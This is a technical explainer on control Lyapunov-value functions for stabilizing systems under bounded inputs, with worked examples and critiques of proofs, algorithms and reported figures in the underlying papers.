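# Control Lyapunov-value functions: stabilization guarantees from reachability analysis by Sylvia Herbert and colleagues

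## Why reaching a goal is different from staying at it

A control Lyapunov-value function (CLVF) is a numerically computed function that shows which starting conditions allow a controller to bring a machine to a goal and keep it there, at a chosen speed and within the limits of its motors. Zheng Gong, Muhan Zhao, Thomas Bewley and Sylvia Herbert of UC San Diego introduced it in 2022, in *Constructing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They wanted to combine Lyapunov theory, which can prove that a system settles but has no general way of producing the proof, with reachability analysis, which computes guarantees systematically but for tasks that do not include settling.

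A self-balancing scooter illustrates the basic terms. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, here its angle of lean and how fast that angle is changing. Its *dynamics* are the rule that gives the state's rate of change from the present state and the *control input*, which is the motor's torque. The input is bounded because the motor has a maximum torque. The scooter stays upright and motionless if it starts that way with the motor idle. This state is an *equilibrium*, but an unstable one, because any small lean grows unless the motor acts. Convergence to the equilibrium is *exponential* at rate γ if, for some constant c, the distance from it after t seconds is at most c·e^(−γt) times the starting distance. With γ = 0.7 per second, this bound halves about every second and falls to roughly a thousandth of its initial value in ten seconds.

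A system with a single number for its state already has the scooter's problem:

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

Here x is the scooter's lean and u is the motor's push. Without a push, the lean grows at a rate proportional to its size. Once x exceeds 1, even the full opposing push, u = −1, leaves dx/dt positive, so the scooter falls over.

### Proving that a system settles

Nobody can check infinitely many trajectories one by one. Lyapunov's method, from the nineteenth century, avoids this with a function that behaves like energy: if it is lowest at the equilibrium and falls everywhere else, the state has to end up at the equilibrium. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) carries the idea over to systems with an input. Gong and colleagues define it by three conditions on a function V in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium:

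- V is *proper*: the states with V below a small enough level form a closed and bounded set around the equilibrium.
- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and its slope varies continuously.
- At every state other than the equilibrium, some allowed input makes V fall. In symbols, dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0 for some allowed u, where f stands for the dynamics.

The last condition can be checked one state at a time, without simulation. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note the same advantage in the safety certificates that engineers later modelled on Lyapunov's theory. If some input achieves the stronger inequality dV/dt ≤ −γV, V shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least γ.

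For the scooter whose state is a single number x, the obvious candidate for a CLF is V = x²/2, which gives dV/dt = x(x + u). With an unlimited motor, the input u = −2x makes dV/dt = −x², so V is a CLF everywhere. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the lowest achievable dV/dt is −|x|(1 − |x|), which is negative only when 0 < |x| < 1, so the same V is a CLF only in the region |x| < 1.

In one dimension a good guess is easy. For nonlinear systems in general there is no recipe, as Camilli, Grüne and Wirth, in *Control Lyapunov Functions and Zubov's Method* (2008), pointed out: the known constructions need equations of a particular structure. One of them is backstepping, which builds V in stages along a chain of equations. Gong and colleagues use it on the system dx₁/dt = −(3/2)x₁² − (1/2)x₁³ − x₂, dx₂/dt = u, where it produces

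V = ½x₁² + ½(x₂ + (3/2)x₁²)².

Without input limits, this is a valid CLF for every state. They then restrict u to between −5 and 5 and warn that such a function may no longer be valid. A short calculation confirms that this one is not. At x₁ = −2, x₂ = 0, the backstepping controller needs u = −20, and under the restriction V rises at a rate of at least 46 whatever the input. Even without the limits, the controller does not give exponential convergence, because once the second bracket is zero, x₁ follows dx₁/dt = −½x₁³, which becomes very slow near zero.

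Sometimes no CLF exists. A continuously differentiable CLF requires a continuous stabilizing feedback law, and Meng and Liu (2026) observe in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* that such a law is not guaranteed to exist. A car that must keep driving at a fixed speed has no equilibrium, and therefore no CLF.

### Computing guarantees instead of guessing them

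Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability treats control as an optimization problem. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An engineer chooses a score for how well a trajectory performs a task. A computer then calculates, for every starting state, the best score that control can guarantee under the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The disturbance may depend on the control applied so far, but not on future control. The *value function* gives this best score for each state. Its sign shows where the task is possible, and a controller can be derived from the function.

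For keeping a system near a point of interest, the natural score is a cost. Let the *loss* h(x) be the distance of state x from that point, and let the cost of a trajectory be the largest loss along it. Leaving disturbances aside, the value function is

V(x) = the minimum, over allowed controls, of the maximum of h(x(s)) over all times s ≥ 0.

If the value V(x) is at most α, some allowed control keeps the system within distance α forever. The states with V ≤ α therefore form a *control invariant set*, a set that some allowed control can keep the system inside forever. It is the largest such set within that distance because, by definition, any state from which the system could stay within α has a value of at most α. V already accounts for input limits because the minimum is taken only over allowed controls.

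The computer does not try out every trajectory. The largest loss over the whole future is either the loss now or the largest loss counted from a moment later, whichever is greater. Letting that moment shrink to nothing turns the observation into a differential condition called a *variational inequality*:

max{ h(x) − V(x), min over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) } = 0.

Either the worst moment is now, so V(x) = h(x), or it lies ahead and the best input holds V constant. In practice, the computer solves a finite-horizon version on a grid of states and lengthens the horizon until the values stop changing. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

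Value functions usually have kinks, often along the line where the best input flips from one extreme to the other. ∇V is undefined at a kink, so the condition can't be checked there. Applying the condition only away from the kinks lets in false solutions. For example, suppose someone walks at unit speed in a corridor that runs from −1 to 1. The time T to the nearer end is 1 − |x|, which is zero at both ends and satisfies |dT/dx| = 1 everywhere except the middle. Infinitely many other functions also satisfy the equation away from their kinks, since any zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 that starts and finishes at zero will do.

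Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions solved this problem in 1983 by introducing the *viscosity solution*. At a kink in the graph, their definition puts into the equation the slopes of smooth curves that touch the graph there from above or below. In the corridor, the size of the slope must be at most 1 for a curve touching from above and at least 1 for a curve touching from below. The peak of 1 − |x| meets these conditions because smooth curves can touch it only from above, and none of them is too steep. A zigzag with a valley fails because a flat curve, whose slope is 0, can touch the valley from below. According to *An Illustrated Guide of the Modern Approaches of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2018), the definition gives uniqueness and stability. An engineer therefore has one right answer to compute, and good approximations approach it. Over a finite horizon, the variational inequality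 for the HJ value function has exactly one viscosity solution.

### Invariance without attraction

Standard HJ reachability analysis does not stabilize a system to a goal after reaching it, as Gong and Herbert (2024) note in *Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for Nonlinear Disturbed Systems*. Hirsch and colleagues list five standard tasks in HJ reachability: being in a set at a final time, touching a target by a final time, staying within constraints until then, and two combinations of these. The score for touching a target depends only on the best moment of the trajectory, so what happens afterward does not affect it. The fixed-speed car can score perfectly by driving over the point of interest, even though it has to leave again at once.

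Gong and colleagues therefore start from the opposite task, avoiding danger, and treat every state away from the goal as dangerous. They express this with a cost equal to the largest distance from the goal. This cost accounts for staying at the goal but doesn't reward getting closer to it.

The example dx/dt = x + u makes the failure plain. With h(x) = |x|, any start outside the interval from −1 to 1 runs away and has infinite value. On the interval the value is |x|. It cannot be lower, because the starting distance counts towards the maximum, and the input u = −x attains it by cancelling the drift and freezing the state where it stands. Suppose the state starts at 0.9:

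| Control from x = 0.9 | What the state does | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.9 for ever | stays at 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u = −1, then u = 0 on arrival | follows 1 − 0.1e^t and rests at 0 after about 2.3 seconds | 0.9 |
| the same push to 0, then out to 0.9 and back, repeatedly | visits the goal and leaves it, for ever | 0.9 |

Every interval from −α to α, with α up to 1, is control invariant, but all three controls are optimal, so the value function gives no reason to prefer the one that ends at the goal. A CLF's level sets have a second property, *attraction*, which means that control can move the state from each level set into a smaller one.

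The computation can return the same value function for a system that can settle and for one that cannot. In this example, |x| falls under u = −1 anywhere strictly inside the interval, so a designer could use it as a CLF despite its kink. But a cart with seized wheels, whose dynamics are dx/dt = 0, also has the value function |x| on the same interval, and no input can move the cart. The designer would therefore have to check separately that V can fall, as with any guess made by hand.

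### Two lines of work behind the idea

One way to reward approach is to add up the loss over time instead of taking its maximum. This is the principle behind a method of the Soviet mathematician V. I. Zubov for systems without control. For an equilibrium at the origin, Zubov's equation is

∇v(x)·f(x) = −φ(x)(1 − v(x))√(1 + ‖f(x)‖²), with v(0) = 0,

where φ is an auxiliary function. Its solution v is a Lyapunov function on the whole region from which the system settles.

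Camilli and colleagues extended the method to systems with control. They charge a running cost g(x, u) at each moment, let W(x) be the smallest total that any control can achieve, and set v = 1 − e^(−W). A state that never settles runs up an infinite bill, so v equals 1 there and lies below 1 exactly where some control brings the system to the origin. Under their conditions on f and g, v is a CLF on that region and the only bounded viscosity solution, with v(0) = 0, of

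min over u of { ∇v(x)·f(x, u) + (1 − v(x))g(x, u) } = 0.

With |x| as the running cost, the one-number scooter has v(x) = 1 − (1 − |x|)e^|x| between −1 and 1. Holding the state at 0.9 now adds 0.9 to the total cost every second indefinitely, while pushing it to the origin adds about 1.4 altogether, so moving to the origin gives the lower total.

The running cost needs care, however. Camilli and colleagues give an example with unlimited inputs in which a running cost of |x| alone makes the smallest total cost zero from every start between 0 and 1, because ever larger inputs reach the origin ever faster. The resulting function cannot serve as a CLF. Their theory also requires an equilibrium, which excludes the fixed-speed car. It does not let the user set a convergence rate, because a finite total cost does not determine how fast the system converges. They worked their examples by hand and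 left numerical methods to others. Meng and Liu's equation adds obstacles but still requires an equilibrium and does not prescribe a convergence rate.

The other line of work comes from Choi, Lee and colleagues, including Herbert. Their 2021 paper, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, deals with *control barrier functions*, the counterparts of CLFs for safety. Such a function B is a safety margin, non-negative on a safe set, and some input must always satisfy dB/dt ≥ −γB. The margin can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never falls below zero. Barrier functions are as hard to find by hand as CLFs, and input limits can invalidate them too. HJ reachability can compute the largest safe set, but its optimal controller is overcautious because it never lets the system move closer to the edge of safety, even from far away.

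Choi and colleagues combined the two by changing the score. Ordinary reachability scores a trajectory by its smallest margin. They multiply the margin at each time s by e^(γs) before taking the smallest, and call the result a *control barrier-value function*. Multiplying by a positive factor cannot change the sign of a margin, so the computation still finds the largest safe set. But a positive margin may now decline at rate γ without lowering the score, so the controller can let the system move closer to the boundary. In a simulation of a point mass with limited acceleration and a disturbance acting on its motion, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 let the mass get close enough to the boundary to reach its target.

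Their guarantee covers staying safe up to a deadline, but it does not make a system settle. They ended the paper with a plan to extend the analysis to CLFs, which Gong and colleagues carried out by applying the growing exponential to the distance from the goal. The factor had allowed a system to drift towards an edge, but here it penalizes delay more and more as time passes. For example, a state held at 0.9 has the amplified loss 0.9e^(γs), which grows without limit.

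## The function and what a finite value proves

Only a loss that shrinks fast enough can offset a growing exponential. If the loss falls like e^(−αs), the amplified loss behaves like e^((γ−α)s), which stays bounded when α is at least γ and grows without limit when α is smaller. Gong and colleagues turned this fact into a definition. Let ℓ(x) be the loss, for now simply the distance h(x) from the point of interest. The CLVF is

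V(x) = inf over controls of sup over times s ≥ 0 of e^(γs)·ℓ(x(s)),

where x(s) is the state at time s on a trajectory that starts at x. The infimum and supremum are a minimum and a maximum that trajectories may approach without attaining.

In effect, V(x) is the smallest constant C for which some control keeps the loss at or below C·e^(−γs) at all times. If V(x) is infinite, no such constant exists, so no control brings the loss down at rate γ from that state. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary HJ value function. Gong and Herbert stress that γ is an amplifier, whereas most of the literature uses a discount factor, which makes later costs count less.

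Their robust version, the R-CLVF, allows for a bounded disturbance d. It is the supremum of the same expression over disturbance strategies, so a finite value guarantees convergence even under the worst disturbance.

### A condition at each state

As in ordinary reachability, split the future at a short time δ. By then the factor has grown to e^(γδ), so everything after δ contributes e^(γδ)V(x(δ)):

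V(x) = inf over controls of max{ sup over s ≤ δ of e^(γs)ℓ(x(s)), e^(γδ)V(x(δ)) }.

As δ shrinks to nothing, this becomes the variational inequality

max{ ℓ(x) − V(x), min over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) + γV(x) } = 0.

The only change is the added term γV(x). The expression ℓ − V is still zero at states where the worst moment is the present, and the expression with the gradient is still zero at states where it comes later. In the second case, the best input now makes V fall at exactly the rate γ instead of holding it constant. With a disturbance, a maximum over d goes in front of the minimum over u.

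Neither expression can be positive, so at every state some allowed input achieves

dV/dt ≤ −γV.

This is the stronger inequality that a designer would want from a CLF, and the computation produces it. Inputs that satisfy it give V(x(s)) ≤ e^(−γs)V(x), and because the loss ℓ never exceeds V, it is at most V(x)e^(−γs). The decay also holds where V is not differentiable, since the equation over a short interval gives V(x(δ)) ≤ e^(−γδ)V(x) under the best control without using a gradient.

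### The example in closed form

For dx/dt = x + u, take γ = 1 and ℓ(x) = |x|. From a start x between 0 and 1, the best control is a full push to the origin, u = −1, and then u = 0. The state follows 1 − (1 − x)e^s, so the amplified loss is e^s − (1 − x)e^(2s). It peaks when e^s = 1/(2(1 − x)). That moment lies in the future only if x exceeds 1/2; from closer in, the loss is already at its worst. Hence

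V(x) = |x| for |x| ≤ 1/2, and V(x) = 1/(4(1 − |x|)) for 1/2 < |x| < 1.

Starting from 0.9, the weighted distance e^s|x(s)| peaks after about 1.6 seconds, when the factor e^s is about 5 and the state has fallen to 0.5, so the value is 2.5. The bound |x(s)| ≤ 2.5e^(−s) holds with equality at that moment, so no smaller constant would work. Starting from 0.99, the value is 25. Three controls tied at 0.9 under the ordinary cost, but only the one that brings the state to the origin and keeps it there has a finite weighted cost.

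Both parts of the variational inequality check out (for positive x; negative x is the mirror image):

- For x up to 1/2, ℓ − V is zero. The slope is 1 and the fastest approach is x − 1, so the gradient expression is (x − 1) + x = 2x − 1, which is not positive.
- For x beyond 1/2, ℓ − V equals −(2x − 1)²/(4(1 − x)), which is negative. The slope is 1/(4(1 − x)²). Multiplied by x − 1, it gives −1/(4(1 − x)), which cancels γV exactly.

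At x = 1, maximum control can only hold the state still, so the loss stays at 1 and the value is infinite. The CLVF therefore exists on the open interval.

In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Gong and Herbert use this system to correct the earlier theory. The 2022 paper defined the CLVF on a compact set, which includes its edge, and concluded from compactness that the finite-horizon values converge to the CLVF uniformly, meaning that one long enough horizon is accurate everywhere. In the example, the domain is open and uniform convergence fails. A horizon of 3 seconds gives the right value at 0.9, but about 16 instead of 25 at 0.99, and about 20 instead of 250 at 0.999. A longer horizon moves the large errors closer to the edge but doesn't remove them, because a horizon of T seconds can never produce a value above e^T. On any closed interval inside the region, convergence is still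 uniform.

In 2022 Gong and colleagues called the CLVF the only Lipschitz solution of the variational inequality, meaning the only one whose steepness is locally limited. In the revision, Gong and Herbert claim uniqueness only for the finite-horizon version. Their example of non-uniqueness fails because the two formulas they give for dx/dt = u, with u between −2 and 2, are algebraically the same under the condition they attach.

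However, the running example has another solution, 2/(1 + x). It is never below |x| on the interval, and since its slope is negative, the best input is u = 1, which gives dV/dt = −V exactly. But that input pushes every state to the right and out of the interval through x = 1. Someone who solved the infinite-time inequality directly could therefore get a function whose best input drives the system away from its goal. Gong and Herbert avoid this by extending a finite horizon, as in ordinary reachability.

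### When the system cannot rest at the goal

A car that must keep moving can't keep its distance from a point at zero. If the loss were this distance, the amplified loss would be infinite from every starting state. The loss is therefore the distance minus the part that no control can remove.

To find that part, one computes the value function with γ = 0, which gives the largest future distance from each state, and takes its minimum a over all states. The states that attain this minimum form the *smallest control invariant set*, and the loss becomes ℓ(x) = h(x) − a. For any rate, the CLVF is then positive outside this set and nowhere else, because the growing factor doesn't change signs. According to *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* (2025), a is zero for a stable equilibrium, and the function is zero at the equilibrium and positive and finite in the rest of its domain.

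"Smallest" is a slightly treacherous word here. Gong and Herbert explain it with a disturbed system:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + d, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u,

with d between −0.5 and 0.5 and u between −1 and 1. They measure distance in the maximum norm, the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The disturbance can always drive x₁ as close to 0.5 as it likes, so the largest future distance is at least 0.5 from every start. The control can freeze x₂ wherever it stands, so having |x₂| anywhere up to 0.5 adds nothing to that figure. Every state in the square with |x₁| ≤ 0.5 and |x₂| ≤ 0.5 therefore has the same value, and the square is the smallest robust control invariant set.

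Other authors call an invariant set "minimal" when it contains no smaller invariant set. In that sense, the segment |x₁| ≤ 0.5 is minimal at any fixed height x₂ between −1 and 1, even far from the origin. The square contains many such segments, so it is not minimal in this sense. It minimizes the largest future distance from the origin rather than its own size. Its shape also depends on how distance is measured, and with ordinary straight-line distance it becomes a disc of radius 0.5. This choice matters in practice because the CLVF guarantees no further progress once the state reaches the edge of the set. Inside the square, the guarantee does not require the controller to bring x₂ to zero, although the controller could do so.

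The car in the 2022 paper drives at speed 1 and turns at up to π radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 1/π, about 0.32. The car can stay at that distance from the point of interest by circling it. A path that stayed closer would have to bend more sharply than the car can turn where the path is farthest from the point. The circle does not contain the point, but the revised theory requires only that the convex hull of some invariant set, here the filled-in disc, contain it.

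Gong and colleagues report a computed minimum of 0.51, 60 per cent more than 1/π, and do not explain the gap. The paper prints the loss as the length of the whole state vector, including heading, but the figure must refer only to position, because a car that keeps its heading within 0.51 radians of one direction drives away. A coarse grid may have inflated the figure.

Subtracting too much only makes the car settle into a larger set than necessary, whereas subtracting too little would leave the loss positive forever and make every value infinite. With 0.51 subtracted and γ = 0.3, a simulated car starting from position (2.5, 2.5) converged to the computed set.

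### The equivalence theorem

The *region of exponential stabilizability* is the set of states from which control can make the system converge exponentially to the smallest control invariant set at rate γ, whatever the disturbance. The main theorem in both the 2022 paper and the revision is that the function exists and is finite exactly on this region.

If stabilization at rate γ is possible from x, then V(x) is finite. Every point of the invariant set lies within distance a of the point of interest, so by the triangle inequality the loss at a state is at most its distance to the set. That distance satisfies the exponential bound with constant c, so the loss multiplied by e^(γs) never exceeds c times the starting distance.

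The converse starts from the decrease condition, which bounds the loss by V(x)e^(−γs). The 2022 proof ends with this bound, described as exponential stabilization to the set. The revision also bounds the distance to the set. To do this, Gong and Herbert take the ratio of V to that distance on a compact part of the region, and argue that it has a positive minimum and a finite maximum because a continuous function on a compact set does. But on the boundary of the invariant set the ratio is zero divided by zero. Continuity elsewhere does not stop the ratio from approaching zero near the boundary, which is where a converging trajectory goes.

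The conclusion still holds in many cases. When the invariant set contains every point within distance a of the point of interest, as with the origin in the running example or the square above, the loss outside the set equals the distance to the set. V is then at least that distance, so the bound follows without dividing near the boundary.

A finite value always proves that the excess distance from the point of interest, beyond a, falls at rate γ. It proves the same of the distance to the smallest invariant set only when the two agree closely enough. They differ, for example, if we keep dx₁/dt = −x₁ + d from the disturbed system, replace the other equation with dx₂/dt = −x₂/4, and use straight-line distance. Now a is 0.5, and the smallest invariant set is the segment from −0.5 to 0.5 on the x₁ axis, because any nonzero x₂ eventually carries the state slightly beyond distance 0.5. For a state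 directly above or below the segment, the distance to the set is |x₂|, which shrinks at rate 1/4. The excess distance is at most √(0.25 + x₂²) − 0.5, which is less than x₂², and x₂² shrinks at rate 1/2. With γ = 1/2 the function is therefore finite and equals V = x₂², but the state approaches the set at a rate of only 1/4.

Even where the theorem holds as stated, c depends on the starting state. In the running example with γ = 1, c is about 2.8 when the starting state is 0.9 and 25 when it is 0.99, and no single constant works for the whole region.

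### Rate against region

A larger γ means a larger factor at every moment, so it can only raise the value, and the region where the value is finite can only shrink or stay the same. Gong and colleagues tested the effect on two coupled angles:

dx₁/dt = −sin x₁ − 0.5 sin(x₁ − x₂),
dx₂/dt = −0.5 sin x₂ − 0.5 sin(x₂ − x₁) + u,

with u between −0.5 and 0.5. They computed the CLVF for several rates and simulated the controller from (−2.2, 2.1). A larger γ gave faster convergence and a smaller computed region. The run with γ = 0 reached the origin too, but only because these dynamics pull the state there without help.

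In the running example the region does not shrink at all. From any start strictly between −1 and 1, a full push reaches the origin in finite time, after which the loss is zero and no exponential can amplify it. Gong and Herbert state the general rule: wherever control can reach the invariant set in finite time, the value is finite for every γ. The price of a higher rate shows up in the constant. For |x| of at least 1/(γ + 1), the value is

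V(x) = (1/(γ + 1))·(γ/((γ + 1)(1 − |x|)))^γ.

| Start | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 25 | 1,481 | about 105,000 |

The same rule casts doubt on the shrinking regions reported in 2022. Near the origin, the two-angle system is almost linear, and the input acts on x₁ through its coupling to x₂. By a standard result of linear control theory, a bounded input can then bring every state close enough to the origin exactly to it in finite time. Any state that control can bring that close should have a finite value at every rate, so the true region should be the same for every positive γ.

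The difference probably comes from how Gong and colleagues drew the regions. They treated every value above a large threshold as infinite, and they describe the resulting regions as under-approximations. With a threshold of 1,000, the start at 0.99 in the table would fall inside the drawn region for γ = 1 and outside it for γ = 2, although the actual region is the same.

Raising γ far enough genuinely shrinks the region when part of the state can approach the set only at a limited speed. In the disturbed system with the square, no input acts on x₁, and under the worst disturbance the excess of |x₁| over 0.5 shrinks like e^(−s) and never reaches zero. For γ up to 1, the region is the whole strip |x₂| < 1. Above 1, it is only the part of the strip where |x₁| is at most 0.5. Gong and Herbert mistakenly say that x₁ reaches ±0.5 in finite time and that the values are therefore finite for every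 γ. This does not affect their computations, which all use rates well below 1.

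## Computing the function and steering with it

For most systems the CLVF has no known formula, so Gong and colleagues approximate it on a grid in two passes. The first pass sets γ = 0 and finds the value a, the part of the distance that no control can remove. The second subtracts a from the loss and uses the chosen γ. Each pass lengthens the horizon until the values stop changing.

The subtraction has to come between the passes. When γ = 0, lowering the loss by a constant lowers every value by the same constant, but when γ is positive, the exponential multiplies that constant too, so subtracting the constant a from the finished function would give a different result.

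Both passes repeat one small step. The computer estimates the slope of V at each grid point from the neighbouring points. For a horizon longer by a short time δ, it then sets

new V(x) = max{ ℓ(x), V(x) + δ·(min over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) + γV(x)) }.

In the running example, dx/dt = x + u with γ = 1, the computation starts from V = |x|. At x = 0.9 the slope of V is 1 and a full push (u = −1) gives dx/dt = −0.1, so the bracket is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. V initially rises by 0.8 per second of added horizon, then levels off at 2.5 once the horizon passes 1.6 seconds. At x = 0.4 the bracket is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the maximum is the loss and V stays at 0.4.

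Outside the region of exponential stabilizability the values never level off, so the computation can't run until the whole grid converges. Gong and colleagues therefore treat values above a threshold as infinite. The stopping rule in the later pseudocode by Gong and Herbert mistakenly uses the smallest change anywhere on the grid. In the running example the value at the origin never changes, so the loop would end after one step. A workable rule uses the largest change among states still below the threshold.

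A designer rarely knows in advance which rates a system can achieve and may have to try several. Gong and Herbert suggest running these trials on a smaller grid that contains part of the smallest control invariant set, then computing the full function only for the chosen rate.

### Starting closer to the answer

In the 2022 algorithm, the second pass starts again from the loss. Gong and Herbert instead start it from the result of the first pass minus *a*. This *warm-starting* would be of little use if the starting guess could change the final answer.

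A computation warm-started from a guess still converges to the true CLVF, provided that the guess is nowhere above it. If one function is nowhere above another, the update step keeps it that way. The update also leaves the true CLVF unchanged, so a guess that starts at or below the true CLVF stays at or below it. The maximum in the update raises every value to at least the loss, and from then on the warm-started values are at least as high as those of an ordinary computation that began from the loss. The ordinary computation rises to the true CLVF, so the warm-started one, which lies between the two, must also converge to it.

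The first pass supplies a suitable guess because it measures the same losses without the growing factor. A guess that is too high can ruin the computation. If the computation in the running example starts from |x| + 0.01, the exponential amplifies the error of 0.01 to about 220 at a horizon of ten seconds, even if the control holds the state at the origin.

Gong and Herbert put the speed-up at 5 to 90 per cent. The times they print show savings of 7 to 32 per cent:

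| System | Grid | From the loss | Warm-started | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state disturbed system, γ = 0.1 | 151 × 151 | 289.7 s | 215.6 s | 26% |
| Same system, γ = 0.2 | 151 × 151 | 258.4 s | 211.5 s | 18% |
| Fixed-speed car, distance includes heading | 51 × 51 × 53 | 386.6 s | 264 s | 32% |
| Fixed-speed car, distance in position only | 51 × 51 × 53 | 207.7 s | 143.4 s | 31% |
| Quadrotor, vertical part | 101 × 101 | 42.72 s | 36.59 s | 14% |
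| Quadrotor, one horizontal part | 17 points for each of 4 states | 887.79 s | 828.27 s | 7% |

The saving depends on how much progress the first pass makes. In the running example it makes none, because it returns |x| on the interval, which is the loss itself. A car facing away from the point of interest has to drive farther from it before it can turn round. The first pass accounts for this detour, so the second pass starts closer to the answer.

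### Splitting a large system into parts

Warm-starting doesn't reduce the number of grid points, which is the main obstacle. Gong and Herbert's largest example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, described by ten states. Even a coarse grid with 17 points per state would have 17¹⁰ points, or about 2 trillion. Storing one copy of the function at eight bytes per point would take 16 terabytes. A four-state subsystem of the same drone needs only 83,521 points. At the speed Gong and Herbert's computer handled that subsystem, the full grid would take more than 600 years.

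Gong and Herbert avoid the full grid because the model splits into three parts that do not affect one another. Each of the two horizontal directions has a position, a velocity, a tilt angle and a tilt rate, and the vertical direction has a height and a velocity. Each part has its own input and disturbance. They compute a CLVF for each part and take the largest of the three values as the drone's value. The two horizontal parts have the same equations, so the reported times add up to about 14 minutes.

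This decomposition is exact if the loss for the whole system is the largest of the parts' losses. The highest loss the system reaches over time is then the highest loss reached by any part. Since the parts share no inputs, the best controls for all of them can be applied at the same time.

Disturbances complicate the condition on the loss. In the two-state system, a disturbance keeps pushing x₁ out to 0.5, while control can bring x₂ to zero. Running the two-pass algorithm on each part separately subtracts 0.5 from |x₁| and nothing from |x₂|. The combined function then describes convergence to the segment |x₁| ≤ 0.5, x₂ = 0, which is a stricter goal than the square around it. The CLVF for the square requires subtracting the larger constant, 0.5, from both |x₁| and |x₂|. The same applies to the quadrotor if its parts have different constants.

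When parts share an input or a limit on their inputs, the largest value can be too low, because each part's value may rely on an input that the other part cannot use. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) studies this error in ordinary HJ reachability. Its simplest case is a point that moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1 and has to reach the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. From (1.5, 1.5), it has to cover 0.5 in each direction. Each part on its own needs 0.5 seconds, but moving at full speed in both directions at once would break the speed limit, so the point actually needs about 0.71 seconds.

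On a grid of 10,201 points, this mismatch made 200 values wrong after one time step of 0.02 seconds and 1,344 wrong after ten. He and colleagues look for errors where the two parts have nearly equal values, recompute those points with the full system, and continue outwards through neighbouring points until the recomputed values agree with the combined ones. After ten steps, the initial test had flagged only 1,001 points, but the outward search found the remaining errors. The procedure took 0.165 seconds, compared with 0.336 seconds for direct computation.

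The repair takes much longer in six dimensions. For a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, on a grid of about 86 million points, 3.89 million values were wrong after one step, and the repair corrected them all. For a horizon of 0.1 seconds, solving the parts took 12 seconds and repairing the result took 251 seconds. A CLVF typically needs a horizon of several seconds.

Gong and Hyun Joe Jeong led a 2024 project at Herbert's Safe Autonomous Systems Lab that looked for cases where a split CLVF is still exact. For each part they compute the *admissible control set*, here the inputs that preserve that part's decrease guarantee. They then follow trajectories and check whether the sets of the two parts always have a value of the shared input in common. Where they do, the largest value is exact. The test system was

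dx₁/dt = x₃ + u₁, dx₂/dt = x₃ + u₂, dx₃/dt = u₃,

which splits into one part with x₁ and x₃ and another with x₂ and x₃. With 61 points per state, direct computation took 102 seconds. The parts took 3.37 seconds and the check another 0.86, and the result matched the direct one throughout the region that passed the check. Gong and Jeong describe this as 30 times faster, but that figure leaves out the check. With the check included, it is about 24 times faster.

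For systems that fail this check, they propose adding the functions of the parts as a fallback. If the same input makes each function fall at rate γ, the sum also falls at rate γ, so it is a valid Lyapunov function, though not the CLVF. In the preprint, they illustrate this with dx₁/dt = x₃, dx₂/dt = x₃, dx₃/dt = u, and report a region from which control brings the system to the origin.

As printed, this system can't do that. Both x₁ and x₂ change at the rate x₃, so their difference stays constant, and no control can bring a state with x₁ ≠ x₂ to the origin. The condition for the fallback also fails arbitrarily close to the origin. For example, at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −0.1, x₃ = 0, one part requires a negative input and the other a positive one. The equations may contain a misprint, since the preprint describes the split using inputs from the previous example that aren't in this one. The argument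 for adding the functions is still sound, but this example doesn't support it.

### Choosing the input

Once the function is on the grid, a controller has to turn it into an input many times a second. Gong and colleagues let the designer supply a reference input u_ref, for example zero to save energy or the output of some other controller. At each moment their controller picks the allowed input that solves

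minimize |u − u_ref|² subject to ∇V(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −γ̄V(x).

In the 2022 version, γ̄ equals γ. Gong and Herbert allow any positive γ̄ up to γ, and they assume that any disturbance makes V rise as fast as possible. When the dynamics and the input limits are both linear in the input, choosing the input is a *quadratic program* (QP), which standard software solves quickly.

When inputs are limited, the constrained optimization in a controller built on a hand-made CLF may have no solution. With a CLVF, a solution exists wherever the function has a gradient, because the variational inequality guarantees an allowed input with dV/dt ≤ −γV. That input also satisfies any weaker constraint.

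In the running example with γ = 1, the value at x = 0.9 is 2.5 and the slope is 25. The constraint is 25(0.9 + u) ≤ −2.5, so the only allowed input is u = −1. If the designer enforces a rate of only 0.5, any input from −1 to −0.95 is allowed, but with u_ref = 0 the state then takes 3.2 seconds to get from 0.9 to 0.5 instead of 1.6.

The controller has more choice of input closer to the goal. With a reference input of zero, the full-rate QP gives u = −2x for |x| up to 1/2 and a full-strength input for larger |x|, so the input varies continuously with the state. The control that attains the CLVF in the earlier calculation instead stays at full strength all the way to the origin and then switches off.

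Gong and colleagues compared the QP controller with backstepping on the two-state system whose hand-made CLF fails once the input is limited. They computed the CLVF with γ = 1 and inputs between −5 and 5. The QP controller respected these limits, while the backstepping controller ran without any. The comparison shows that the CLVF can account for limits that the hand-made design ignores, but not how backstepping would perform with its input cut off at ±5, which an engineer with this motor would probably try first.

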